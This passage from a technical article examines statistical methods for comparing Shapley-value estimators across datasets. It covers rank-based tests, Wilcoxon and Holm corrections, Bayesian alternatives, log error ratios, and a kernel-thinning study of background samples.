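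Several games from one dataset, such as shapiq's 26 California Housing games, raise the same problem.

The tests also ignore how much the errors vary between runs. On California, Leverage SHAP's third quartile (0.000231) is below the optimized version's first quartile (0.000279), so Leverage SHAP almost always does better. On Communities, its third quartile (15.3) is above the optimized version's median (13.0), so a single run of Leverage SHAP could easily have the larger error. Yet both datasets contribute the same one-place difference in rank. The *Manual* of a software package that draws critical difference diagrams warns about this and recommends checking that each score comes from a large enough sample.

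### Pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction

That package replaces the Nemenyi test with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for each pair of methods. The Wilcoxon test takes the difference in error between two methods on each dataset and ranks these differences by absolute size. It then adds up the ranks separately for the datasets that favor each method. If the methods were equivalent, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one, so the two sums should be similar. The test statistic $T$ is the smaller sum.

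Plain Kernel SHAP has a larger error than the optimized version on all eight datasets, so $T=0$. Eight random signs all agree with probability 2/2⁸, which gives a p-value of 0.0078. Comparing plain Kernel SHAP with Leverage SHAP gives the same result. For the optimized version against Leverage SHAP, the test leaves out the tie on IRIS, and the remaining seven differences give a p-value of 2/2⁷ = 0.0156.

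Running three tests gives chance three opportunities to produce a false positive. Holm's procedure corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the last by 1. An adjusted value may not be lower than the one before it:

| Pair | Datasets won by the second method | p-value | After Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, optimized | 8 of 8 | 0.0078 | 0.023 |
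| Kernel SHAP, Leverage SHAP | 8 of 8 | 0.0078 | 0.023 |
| Optimized, Leverage SHAP | 7 of 7 | 0.0156 | 0.023 |

All three pairs now differ significantly. A diagram based on these tests would have the same three average ranks but no bars, so a reader needs to know which test a diagram uses. The three pairs would still differ significantly without IRIS, where two of the three methods do no sampling. Each p-value would then be 0.0156 and each adjusted value 0.047, just below 0.05.

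The improvement comes from the Wilcoxon test more than from Holm's correction. García and Herrera apply Holm's procedure to the gaps in average rank. Here, dividing each gap by the standard error of 0.5 used above gives p-values of 0.0001, 0.034 and 0.080 for the three pairs of estimators. Holm's procedure compares 0.034 with 0.025 and stops, so it doesn't separate either neighboring pair.

García and Herrera also describe a refinement by Shaffer, which relies on the fact that once one pair of three methods differs, at most one of the other two pairs can be equal. The second p-value therefore only needs to be below 0.05. This threshold separates plain from optimized Kernel SHAP but not optimized Kernel SHAP from Leverage SHAP. In García and Herrera's example, with five classifiers on 30 datasets, the Nemenyi test separates four of the ten pairs, Holm's procedure five and Shaffer's six. A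 more computationally intensive method by Bergmann and Hommel separates eight.

The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences across datasets, so the units of the attribution errors matter again. They have no effect in this example, but only because the differences between two methods all have the same sign. Suppose the optimized version had beaten Leverage SHAP on Adult by the same margin. In the units of the table above, the difference on Adult is the smallest of the seven, so $T=1$ and the p-value is 0.03. In relative squared error, it is the second largest, so $T=6$ and the p-value is 0.22. Relative errors or logarithms are therefore a better input for this test than raw errors.

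### Eight estimators on eight problems

The Wilcoxon test is not always the more powerful choice. In the tests of OddSHAP by Fumagalli and colleagues, eight estimators have results on all eight problems. Ranking these eight by mean squared error gives the following averages:

| Estimator | Average rank |
|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 2.13 |
| Leverage SHAP | 2.88 |
| Tree-fitting estimator without correction | 4.25 |
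| Permutation sampling | 4.81 |
| SVARM | 6.00 |
| MSR | 6.81 |
| FourierSHAP | 7.88 |

The published average ranks differ slightly because they also include three estimators with results on only some of the problems. PolySHAP, for example, has the same published average as Leverage SHAP, 3.25, but its average covers only four problems. On those four, Leverage SHAP averages 3.75, even though it has a lower error than PolySHAP on three of them. The Friedman test requires a result for every method on every dataset, so a diagram has to leave out either the estimators with missing results or the problems where those results are missing.

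For the eight complete estimators, the critical difference is 3.71. OddSHAP and permutation sampling are 3.56 ranks apart, so a bar would join them, even though OddSHAP has the lower error on every problem, by factors ranging from 9 to about 10,000.

Pairwise Wilcoxon tests do even worse here than the Nemenyi test, which separates OddSHAP from the bottom three. With eight problems, a Wilcoxon p-value cannot be lower than 0.0078, and Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest of the 28 p-values by 28. The smallest adjusted p-value is therefore at least 0.22, so the tests cannot separate any pair, whatever the errors are. Separating a pair would require at least 11 problems.

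When the aim is only to find out whether a new method beats the existing ones, Demšar recommends comparing it with each of them and not testing the other pairs. The Bonferroni–Dunn test does this with the same formula but a smaller multiplier, 2.690 instead of 3.031 for eight methods. This lowers the critical difference to 3.29, so the difference in average rank between OddSHAP and permutation sampling becomes significant. The researcher has to choose the comparison before seeing the results, because picking the winner afterward and testing only its lead would bring back the problem of multiple comparisons.

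## Objections to average ranks and the proposed replacements

In the three-estimator example, plain Kernel SHAP has the largest error on all eight datasets. Removing it leaves the average ranks of the other two unchanged, at 1.94 for optimized Kernel SHAP and 1.06 for Leverage SHAP, a gap of 0.875. But the critical difference falls from 1.17 for three methods to 0.69 for two, so the gap becomes significant under the Nemenyi test even though neither estimator's errors have changed.

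### Verdicts that depend on the other competitors

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that the other methods in a comparison should be irrelevant to the verdict on any two. In the Nemenyi test they matter twice. The critical difference grows with the number of methods, and the gap between two methods grows when others rank between them. Four comparisons involving the same two estimators on the same eight datasets show both effects:

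| Estimators in the comparison | Gap in average rank | Critical difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP alone | 0.875 | 0.69 | Yes |
| With plain Kernel SHAP | 0.875 | 1.17 | No |
| With plain Kernel SHAP and one estimator between the two | 1.75 | 1.66 | Yes |
| With plain Kernel SHAP and seven more that rank below both | 0.875 | 4.79 | No |

(The estimator in the third row is hypothetical. Its error lies between the other two on seven datasets, and all three tie on IRIS.)

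Benavoli and colleagues construct a case in which the average-rank test finds a significant difference between two equally good algorithms. On 20 datasets, A and B each beat the other ten times, always by 30 points of accuracy, so a test on these two alone gives a p-value of 1. In a pool of five, the other three algorithms all rank between A and B when B wins, but none does when A wins. B therefore ranks four places above A when it wins and only one place below when it loses. Their average ranks differ by 1.5, which exceeds the significance threshold of 1.4.

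Ranking weaker variants of a new method alongside it can also exaggerate its advantage over an existing method in average rank. The variants may fall between the two methods and widen the gap when the new method wins, but they rank below both when it loses and so do not affect the gap. Papers on estimators often include such variants to show which component helps, so it is safer to keep them out of the main diagram.

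The pool can also hide a real difference. In a second constructed case, B's scores are on average 1.5 standard deviations higher than A's, and three other algorithms are far better than both. With 20 datasets, the sign test, which counts only wins, detects the difference between A and B 94 percent of the time, while the rank-based test detects it 4.6 percent of the time. Both tests use the same gap between A and B, but the rank-based test divides it by a standard error √5 times as large because it assumes that all orders of the five algorithms are equally likely. That assumption is hard to defend, since researchers run the test only after the Friedman test has rejected it.

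The same problem occurs with real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a refined version of it on 54 datasets, each time adding two of five other classifiers to the pool. The two differed significantly by average ranks in seven of the ten possible pools. A Wilcoxon test on the pair gives a p-value of 0.0002 whatever else is in the pool. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend testing each pair with the Wilcoxon or sign test and correcting for the number of tests.

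### Reversing an order on 108 datasets

The order of the methods on the diagram still comes from average ranks, so it can change with the set of competitors even when the tests are pairwise. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, using published accuracies of time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. InceptionTime, a deep-learning method, ranked ahead of DrCIF, which uses features of intervals in the series, but the difference was not significant. After they replaced ResNet, a weaker deep-learning method, with STSF, a weaker interval method, DrCIF ranked ahead of InceptionTime and the difference was significant.

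Artificial competitors can produce the same reversal. Each was a weakened version of a real classifier, made by averaging its accuracies with those of a much poorer one. When a weakened DrCIF replaced a weakened TS-CHIEF in the comparison, DrCIF overtook TS-CHIEF, again with a significant difference. A method beats its own weakened version on most datasets, which improves its average rank.

The Wilcoxon p-value for a pair depends only on that pair's results, so the changes in significance come from Holm's correction. In the estimator example, all three pairs differ significantly after the correction. Adding two estimators that are worse than the other three on every dataset increases the number of pairs to ten. Holm's correction then raises the smallest p-value from 0.0078 to 0.078, and no pair differs significantly any more.

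Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues measured how the significance of differences among four strong classifiers changes with the other classifiers in the comparison. They added every possible set of four from 19 others. The 3,876 sets produced four different patterns of significance among the original four, in 123, 1,876, 680 and 1,197 cases, so even the most common pattern appeared in fewer than half of them.

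They conclude that benchmarks should drop corrections for multiple comparisons. A researcher who wants to report that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best one can get that result by adding competitors. A proper correction would also have to count every variant that the researcher tried and discarded, and readers rarely know that number. Without a correction, however, eight equivalent estimators form 28 pairs, of which about 1.4 would differ significantly by chance at the 5 percent level. It is reasonable to use uncorrected p-values to describe single pairs, but not to pick out the significant ones and present them as discoveries.

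### The Multiple Comparison Matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose replacing the critical difference diagram with the Multiple Comparison Matrix, a grid with a row and a column for each method. Each cell compares the row method with the column method, giving the mean difference in score, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. Color shows the mean difference, and bold type marks p-values below a chosen level. The methods appear in order of mean score. Adding a method adds a row and a column but cannot change the existing cells or the relative order of the existing methods.

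In their example with five classifiers, the cell for ROCKET against H-InceptionTime gives a mean accuracy difference of 0.0008, a record of 51 wins, 8 ties and 49 losses, and a p-value of 0.75, which shows that the two are practically level. The win counts in the grid also give the average ranks, 2.88 for ROCKET and 2.86 for H-InceptionTime. A critical difference diagram would thus put H-InceptionTime slightly ahead, although ROCKET wins more often head to head and has the higher mean accuracy.

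A full grid for the eight estimators ranked earlier would have 28 distinct cells with three statistics each, which is much harder to read than eight points on a critical difference diagram. A paper evaluating a new method can show only that method's row, with the existing methods as columns.

The grid suits accuracy better than attribution error because it averages over datasets to order the methods and calculate their mean differences. With the raw errors of the three estimators, the Communities data would largely determine both the order and the mean differences.

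### Many tiny wins and a few large losses

Average ranks also discard the size of each win. Suppose two estimators explain 20 models that all predict probabilities, so that their MAEs are comparable:

| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE on 18 datasets | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| MAE on 2 datasets | 0.210 | 0.010 |
| Average rank | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Mean MAE | 0.030 | 0.011 |

The critical difference is 0.44, so A is significantly better by average rank. Yet its mean error is almost three times B's, and on two datasets its attributions are useless. Most people would choose B, because its error is 0.001 higher on most datasets but it avoids an error of 0.21 on the rest.

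The Wilcoxon test takes some account of the size of the differences, but it still favors A here. A's two losses are the largest differences and get ranks 19 and 20, while its 18 wins take ranks 1 to 18. The smaller rank sum is therefore 39 out of 210, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The result would be the same if A's error on the two datasets where it loses were 2,000.

Ranks also distort comparisons of many methods. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) points out that the gap between first and fifth place counts the same as the gap between 21st and 25th, however close the methods are in performance.

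One response is to standardize the scores on each dataset. Henderson and Fulcher (2026), in *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, compared six software libraries on 124 problems. For each problem, they subtracted the mean accuracy and divided by the standard deviation, so a score of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean. This removes the units and keeps the relative size of the differences. It would also work for attribution errors, although one very inaccurate estimator would inflate the standard deviation and push the other estimators' scores closer together. Like ranks, the scores depend on which competitors are included, because the mean and standard deviation are computed from them.

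Henderson and Fulcher also tested each pair of libraries on each problem separately, using 30 resampled splits of the data, and found no significant difference in 85.3 percent of the comparisons. They argue that ranking such similar results imposes a false hierarchy. Demšar had already given a counterexample to counting only significant wins. If A beats B on all of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly, luck could explain any single win but not all 1,000. Two libraries can therefore show no significant difference on most single problems and still differ consistently across problems. The 85.3 percent figure does show that most differences are small compared with the variation between splits, which matters to someone choosing a library for one problem.

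### MARS: weighting the ranks

*MARS*, whose name stands for Magnitude-Aware Rank Statistics, keeps the diagram but multiplies each rank by a weight. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of method $j$ on dataset $i$, with higher scores better, and let $b_i$ and $a_i$ be the best and worst scores on that dataset. The weight is

$$w_{ij}=\frac{b_i-a_i}{s_{ij}-a_i},$$

and the method's final score is the average of rank times weight over the datasets. (Errors need a minus sign first.) The best method has a weight of 1, and the weight rises as a method gets closer to the worst one. The worst method would require division by zero. It instead gets the largest weight among the others plus the largest jump between neighboring weights, or plus 1 if there is no jump. MARS also multiplies the critical difference by the ratio of the standard deviation of the weighted ranks to that of ordinary ranks.

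The paper tests the method on six invented scenarios and no real benchmark. The first scenario has three methods on 40 datasets, and the formula gives these scores:

| | Accuracy, first 20 datasets | Accuracy, last 20 | Average rank | MARS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 1.52 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3 | 9.80 |

A and B have the same average rank, even though B loses to A by 0.45 on half of the datasets and wins by only 0.01 on the other half. MARS sensibly puts A clearly ahead.

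This success depends on C. With only two methods, the winner on a dataset always scores 1 and the loser 2 × 2 = 4, whatever the difference between them. Without C, A and B would both average 2.5 and tie again. For the same reason, MARS would give the wrong result in the MAE example, where the two estimators would score 1.3 (A) and 3.7 (B). MARS therefore resolves the objection about magnitude only when there are at least three methods, and it makes the dependence on competitors worse.

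Its scale also fits attribution errors poorly. On California, optimized Kernel SHAP has 12 times the relative squared error of Leverage SHAP, but its weight is only 1.10 and its score 2.2 instead of 2, because both methods are far better than plain Kernel SHAP, which sets the scale. Conversely, a method that barely beats the worst one can get a very large weight. In the second scenario, A has an accuracy of 0.10 on ten datasets where C has 0.08 and B has 0.95. A's weight on those datasets is 43.5, and they supply 97 percent of its total score, although ranks were supposed to prevent a few datasets from dominating.

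MARS has too little power in the sixth scenario, which simulates eight methods on 40 datasets. It fails to separate a method with a base accuracy of 0.92 from one with 0.85. The paper presents this as realistic because noise could sometimes reverse their order, but each method's own noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the rest of the noise affects all methods equally. The weaker method should therefore win on about one dataset in 150, so 40 datasets provide very strong evidence of a difference.

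### Significance tests and the Bayesian alternative

A more basic objection is that significance tests answer the wrong question. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), which Demšar coauthored, argues for abandoning them in machine learning.

A p-value is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if two methods were equivalent, but researchers usually want the probability that one method is better, given the results. Two methods are also almost never exactly equivalent. Estimators that sample coalitions differently will have slightly different expected errors, so with enough datasets, a test will detect a difference even if it is too small to matter. When a test detects no difference, researchers cannot tell whether the methods are practically equal or there were too few datasets.

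The Bayesian alternative first defines a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers, Benavoli and colleagues use one percentage point of accuracy. The analysis then gives the probabilities that the first method is practically better, that the second is, and that they are practically equivalent.

The Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test draws random weights for the datasets that add up to 1, with a small extra weight for an imaginary dataset on which the methods tie. For each draw, it averages the differences for every pair of datasets and adds up the weights of the pairs separately for averages below, inside and above the region of equivalence. After 150,000 draws, the probability of each conclusion is the share of draws in which it has the most weight.

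The Bayesian test can contradict the ordinary test. On 54 datasets, a decision-tree algorithm and a slightly modified version differ with a p-value near zero, but the Bayesian probability that they are practically equivalent is 1.000. Two refinements of naive Bayes have a p-value of 0.65, which is inconclusive by itself, while their Bayesian probability of equivalence is 0.96. For ROCKET and InceptionTime, which have an ordinary p-value of 0.15, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues report a 77.7 percent probability that ROCKET is better and a 17.3 percent probability that the two are equivalent.

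A simpler Bayesian sign test counts datasets instead of pairs of datasets and can be worked out by hand for optimized Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP. If squared errors within 10 percent of each other count as equivalent, Leverage SHAP is practically better on seven datasets and equivalent on IRIS. With the same prior weight on equivalence (0.5 of a dataset), the share of datasets on which Leverage SHAP is practically better follows a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 1.5. The probability that this share exceeds one half is 0.98.

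If only a factor of two counts as a practical difference, Leverage SHAP is better on three datasets and equivalent on five, and the probability falls to 0.18. The conclusion depends heavily on this threshold, and a user who needs only a rough ranking of features may well choose a factor of two. An ordinary test does not require this choice, but that user also cannot use it to decide whether switching estimators is worthwhile.

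Benavoli and colleagues prefer a third method, a hierarchical model, because it uses every repeated run instead of one average per dataset. It estimates a true difference for each dataset and pulls noisy estimates toward the overall average. Its results can differ sharply from those of the Bayesian Wilcoxon test. In one comparison, that test gives a probability of 0.91 that the first classifier is practically better, while the hierarchical model gives 0.46, with 0.51 for equivalence. Estimator benchmarks usually have many runs per dataset, so the model would suit them if its published settings were changed. The prior restricts the average difference to between −1 and 1, which always holds for differences in accuracy but not for differences in MAE measured in dollars.

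None of these Bayesian comparisons depends on the other methods in the study or corrects for the number of pairs compared. Benavoli and colleagues rely on the region of equivalence to limit false alarms and leave a joint model of many methods to future work.

### The case for ranks

Despite these objections, average rank is still perhaps the most common way to compare several algorithms, according to *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*. The main reason is that ranks need no common unit. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring ranks to averages of raw scores, although it too notes their limitations.

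In explanation research, *DCFO* (2025) compares four methods for finding counterfactuals, the small changes to an input that would alter a model's output. A good counterfactual is close to the original input, but distances in a dataset with five features are not comparable with distances in one with 100. The study therefore ranks the methods by distance on each of 50 datasets and draws a critical difference diagram, which reduces 200 results to four average ranks and a few bars. *From Uniform to Learned Knots* (2026) similarly ranks ways of encoding numerical data on every pairing of a dataset and a model, so it uses each dataset more than once.

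An estimator's average rank depends on its competitors, but this is less of a problem when the pool is fixed in advance and the ranks only describe the results. Saying that an estimator ranks second on average among these eight is accurate and useful. It becomes misleading when readers assume the rank would hold in another pool, or treat the gap between two ranks as a measure of how much better one estimator is.

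### Log error ratios

Wilcoxon tests on raw errors again require comparing errors in different units. Demšar notes that the test assumes differences are comparable between datasets, though "only qualitatively", meaning that a larger difference must count for more than a smaller one. Raw MAEs do not meet even this weaker assumption when the models' outputs are in different units.

Suppose estimator A's MAE is 30 to 60 percent lower than B's on seven models that predict probabilities, a difference of 0.002 to 0.03. On an eighth model, which predicts house prices, A's MAE is $420 and B's is $400. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.20 if the house-price errors are measured in dollars, because A's loss is then the largest of the eight differences, but 0.016 if they are measured in millions of dollars, because it is then the smallest.

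The logarithm of the ratio of the two errors,

$$\ell_i=\ln\frac{\text{MAE}_{A,i}}{\text{MAE}_{B,i}},$$

avoids this, because the ratio has no units. For the house prices, $\ell$ is ln(420/400) = 0.05 in any currency. On the other models it lies between −0.36 and −0.92, so the loss gets rank 1 and the p-value is 0.016. Logarithms also treat the two estimators symmetrically. Doubling the error gives +0.69 and halving it gives −0.69, whereas in percentages these would be +100 and −50. The Wilcoxon test assumes symmetry around zero when the methods are equivalent, so this matters for its accuracy as well.

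Demšar's doubts about logarithms concern accuracies, which already share a scale and often lie close together. Accuracies of 0.90 and 0.88 differ by 0.020 and their logarithms differ by 0.022, so taking logarithms changes little. Logarithms have a much larger effect on errors that range from 0.000005 to 130, as in the table of raw errors.

Log ratios also make the Multiple Comparison Matrix usable for estimators. The cells below use the mean relative squared errors from Musco and Witter's tests at 10 coalitions per feature, without IRIS. Each one contains the geometric mean of the error ratios, the number of datasets on which the column estimator has the lower error, and the uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value:

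| | Optimized Kernel SHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Kernel SHAP | 6.2 times the error; 7 of 7; p = 0.016 | 16 times the error; 7 of 7; p = 0.016 |
| Optimized Kernel SHAP | | 2.6 times the error; 7 of 7; p = 0.016 |

The p-values are identical because the direction is the same on every dataset, and only the ratios show that the first improvement is larger than the second. Adding more estimators would not change these cells.

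Datasets with huge error ratios, like IRIS, need separate treatment, and the log ratio is undefined when an error is exactly zero. One option is to divide the difference between the two errors by their average, as Demšar describes for scores. The result has no units, and its absolute value never exceeds 2. It always increases with the log ratio, so a Wilcoxon test gives the same result with either measure.

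Even with log ratios, tiny wins can outweigh large losses. In the example with 18 small wins, a Wilcoxon test on the log ratios still favors A because it uses only their order. Yet the geometric mean of the ratios is 1.24, so A's error is typically 24 percent higher than B's. When the test and the average ratio favor different estimators, it is worth checking the results on individual datasets before naming a winner.

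## Compress then explain: error, deviation and ranks in one study

An estimator that evaluates every coalition can still give wrong attributions if its background rows are unrepresentative. Most software draws those rows at random. Baniecki and colleagues ask whether a carefully chosen sample of the same size gives better estimates. Their method, compress then explain, keeps the estimator but replaces the random background with rows selected by an algorithm called kernel thinning. They report the MAE, its deviation over repeated runs and average ranks over many datasets, so the study shows how these three summaries work together.

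### How kernel thinning selects rows

A good background sample gives nearly the same averages as the full data. Kernel thinning selects rows before anyone runs the model, so it needs a measure of similarity that works for many possible models. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between the two averages that any function in a large family of smooth functions can produce. The MMD can be calculated from the similarities between rows:

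$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar k(\text{full},\text{full})+\bar k(\text{sample},\text{sample})-2\,\bar k(\text{full},\text{sample}).$$

Here the kernel $k(x,y)$ is the similarity of two rows, and $\bar k$ is its average over all pairs of rows from the two sets. The study uses a Gaussian kernel with a standard width, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/4d)$ for $d$ features. Identical rows have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls toward 0 as the distance between rows grows.

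Suppose the full data consist of four rows with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the background may contain only two of them:

| Rows used | Mean of the feature | Share with value 1 or 2 | MMD | MMD after rescaling the feature to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0 and 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

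The other three pairs are the complements of these and have the same MMDs. On the original scale, 0 and 2 are the best choice. They give the right average for a model that returns 1 only for middle values, but not for a model that returns the feature itself. A small MMD therefore helps limit the error across many possible models, but it does not guarantee that the sample is the best one for the model at hand.

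With thousands of rows, there are far too many samples to compare them all. Kernel thinning, which Raaz Dwivedi and Lester Mackey introduced in 2021, searches for a good one in three steps:

1. Take the rows two at a time and send one of each pair to each of two halves. The choice is random, but the odds favor whichever assignment keeps the halves similar.
2. Split the halves again in the same way until the pieces have the desired size.
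3. Keep the piece with the smallest MMD from the full data, then swap its rows for others wherever that lowers the MMD further.

Baniecki and colleagues use a fast version, Compress++, which works on small blocks of data and merges the results. It reduces $n$ rows to about $\sqrt n$. Compressing 20,000 rows to 128 takes less than a second on a personal computer and requires no model evaluations.

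The last column of the table shows that the scale of the features matters. After rescaling, 0 and 3 have the smallest MMD because the kernel is wide compared with the data, and with a wide kernel, a low MMD mainly means that the sample's mean is close to the data's. The features in five of the study's datasets lie between 0 and 1, so even rows as far apart as possible have a similarity of $e^{-1/4}$, or 0.78. On those datasets, the algorithm mostly matches the features' means, and their spreads and correlations to a lesser degree. That may be enough for a smooth model, but the selected sample could miss a narrow range of values where the output changes sharply. Baniecki and colleagues used the default settings and left tuning them to future work.

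The study also includes clustering as a baseline for choosing representative rows. The k-medoids algorithm divides the data into groups and keeps the most central row of each. This covers the data well but can distort the averages. For example, if 90 rows have the value 0 and 10 have the value 1, the two medoids are 0 and 1, and their unweighted mean is 0.5 instead of 0.1. On the five datasets where Baniecki and colleagues measured how closely each sample matched the full distribution, clustering was not consistently better than random sampling, while kernel thinning was better on all four distance measures.

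### What the error bound guarantees

The value $v(S)$ is an average over background rows of a single function, the model's output with the known features held fixed. Baniecki and colleagues use this to bound the error in $v$ from replacing the full background with a sample:

$$|v_{\text{full}}(S)-v_{\text{sample}}(S)|\le C\cdot\text{MMD},$$

where $C$ is a limit on the size of the model's output. Each contribution in Shapley's formula is a difference between two coalition values, so under this bound no SHAP value can change by more than $2C\cdot\text{MMD}$. A similar bound covers global explanations.

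The guarantee is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the proof replaces each background row with a narrow probability distribution around it, but the software averages the model over the rows themselves. The two averages can differ for a tree model, whose output jumps at each split. Second, one step of the proof replaces the integral of the squared output over the whole feature space with $C^2$. This works if the space has a volume of at most 1, as it does when every feature lies between 0 and 1. Standardized features typically range over several units each, so the constant would have to grow with the volume, which increases quickly with the number of features.

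An earlier workshop version bounded the error by a stricter distance, the total variation distance. It acknowledged that a small MMD does not guarantee a small total variation distance and that counterexamples are easy to construct. The theory gives good reason to expect an improvement, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

### Datasets, models and explanations

The experiments use five datasets from OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanation methods, and 48 from OpenML, a public repository. The OpenXAI datasets come with trained neural networks. For OpenML, Baniecki and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on each of the 30 datasets with fewer than 32 features and a small neural network on each of the other 18. Every dataset has more than 1,000 validation rows, which the samples summarize.

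The study covers six estimators, four of which estimate Shapley values: Kernel SHAP, Permutation SHAP, Kernel SAGE and Permutation SAGE. With its default settings, Permutation SHAP averages contributions over ten feature orders. Expected Gradients and Feature Effects also average over data, but they do not estimate Shapley values of the coalition games used so far. Expected Gradients multiplies a neural network's gradient by the difference between the input and a background row, and averages the result over points between the two. Feature Effects records how the average prediction changes as one or two features move over a grid of values.

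Each sample has about $\sqrt n$ rows, so a validation set of 1,000 rows yields a sample of 32. Baniecki and colleagues repeated every sample-based experiment 33 times and scored each repeat by MAE. The repeats matter for kernel thinning too, because its random splits select different rows each time.

For SAGE, a sample can replace the background alone or the labelled foreground rows as well. On average, kernel thinning had a smaller advantage over random sampling when it selected both than when it selected only the background. It selects rows using only their features, but SAGE's losses also depend on the labels. Baniecki and colleagues suggest a version of kernel thinning that takes the labels into account. Using a small foreground sample also adds error. In the five-feature linear model used earlier, 128 random labelled rows leave a standard error of 0.56 for the most important feature,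 which is 14 percent of its exact value.

### A reference that is partly an estimate

Baniecki and colleagues score each estimate against an explanation that uses the full validation set as its background. This removes the error from choosing a few rows but not the error from sampling coalitions, so the reference is not always exact. When an explanation method is random, they compute the reference three times and average the results.

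The remaining noise depends on the estimator and the number of features. By default, the SHAP software lets Kernel SHAP sample $2d+2{,}048$ coalitions for $d$ features. This is enough to cover all 128 coalitions on *compas*, a criminal-justice dataset with 7 features, and all 1,024 on *gmsc*, a credit dataset with 10, so the reference values for both are exact for the chosen rows. *heloc*, another credit dataset, has 23 features and therefore more than 8 million coalitions, so its reference values are estimates. SAGE runs stop once their standard errors are a small enough fraction of the range of the estimates, so a SAGE run on the full data is not necessarily less noisy than one on 32 background rows.

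The effect of this noise on the measured error is easy to calculate. Let $\phi$ be the value that the reference runs would average to if repeated forever, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single run. The mean $\bar R$ of three independent runs has a variance of $\sigma^2/3$. Write the measured error of an estimate $\hat\phi$ as

$$\hat\phi-\bar R=(\hat\phi-\phi)-(\bar R-\phi).$$

Squaring gives the squares of the two terms and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the reference runs are independent of the estimate and have a mean of $\phi$. This leaves

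$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi-\bar R)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi-\phi)^2\bigr]+\frac{\sigma^2}{3}.$$

The noise in the reference therefore adds one third of a single run's variance to the measured squared error, whichever estimator is being tested.

In the three-feature game from the beginning, a run that draws one random order has variances of 2.25, 6 and 2.25 for the three features. Their average, 3.5, would be the run's mean squared error against exact values. The error would rise to 4.67 if the reference were the mean of three such runs. Averaging an order with its reverse gives exact values in this game, but the noise in that reference would make it appear to have an error of 1.17, a quarter of the single-order run's error.

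The same thing happens when two background samples are compared. Suppose the choice of rows contributes a squared error of 9 with random sampling and 1 with kernel thinning. In both cases, coalition sampling adds a variance of 3 and reference noise adds 1. The measured totals are 9 + 3 + 1 = 13 and 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, so the root-mean-square error falls by 38 percent, while the part due to the background falls from 3 to 1, or by 67 percent. This measurement may therefore understate how much better the background is.

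MAE has no equally simple rule, because absolute errors do not add like variances. For normally distributed errors, MAE is proportional to the root-mean-square error. The measured MAE of a full-background run with variance $\sigma^2$ would then be about 15 percent too high, since $\sqrt{4/3} \approx 1.15$.

Repeating the tested estimate 33 times does not average this noise away if all 33 estimates are scored against the same reference. It does not show up in the "±" of the results either. But the three reference runs provide a correction. If they give a feature the values 7, 8 and 9, their sample variance is 1, and subtracting a third of it from the measured squared error removes the excess on average. (The correction does not remove a bias that all three runs share.)

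For large datasets, the study also cuts the validation set to 20 times the size of the compressed sample, which is 2,560 rows for a sample of 128. Those rows are a reasonable target if the samples are drawn from them, but they would have a background error of their own if they stood in for a larger dataset. If they were chosen at random, the variance would be about one-twentieth that of a random sample of 128. This is small compared with the error of random sampling, but less so compared with that of kernel thinning.

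### Errors and deviations on three datasets

The published results for SHAP and SAGE on the OpenXAI datasets give the mean error, in scaled units, for random sampling and kernel thinning. The table shows five of these comparisons, with the standard deviation of the MAE over repeats for two of them. *Gaussian* is a synthetic dataset with 20 features, and *adult* contains census data on income. The last column shows the square of the ratio of the two errors, for reasons explained below.

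| Dataset | Estimator | MAE, random sample | MAE, kernel thinning | Reduction | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | Kernel SHAP | 67 ± 15 | 41 ± 7 | 39% | 2.7 |
| gaussian | Permutation SAGE | 52 ± 26 | 29 ± 7 | 44% | 3.2 |
| adult | Permutation SHAP | 73 | 58 | 21% | 1.6 |
| adult | Kernel SAGE | 65 | 41 | 37% | 2.5 |
| adult | Permutation SAGE | 63 | 38 | 40% | 2.7 |

Chance does not plausibly explain the first two differences. With 33 repeats, the standard error is 2.9 for the difference of 26 on *heloc* and 4.7 for the difference of 23 on *gaussian*. These standard errors describe the average over many samples, but a user draws only one. If the MAEs were roughly normal, a single random sample would still have a lower MAE than a single thinned one about 6 percent of the time on *heloc* and 20 percent on *gaussian*.

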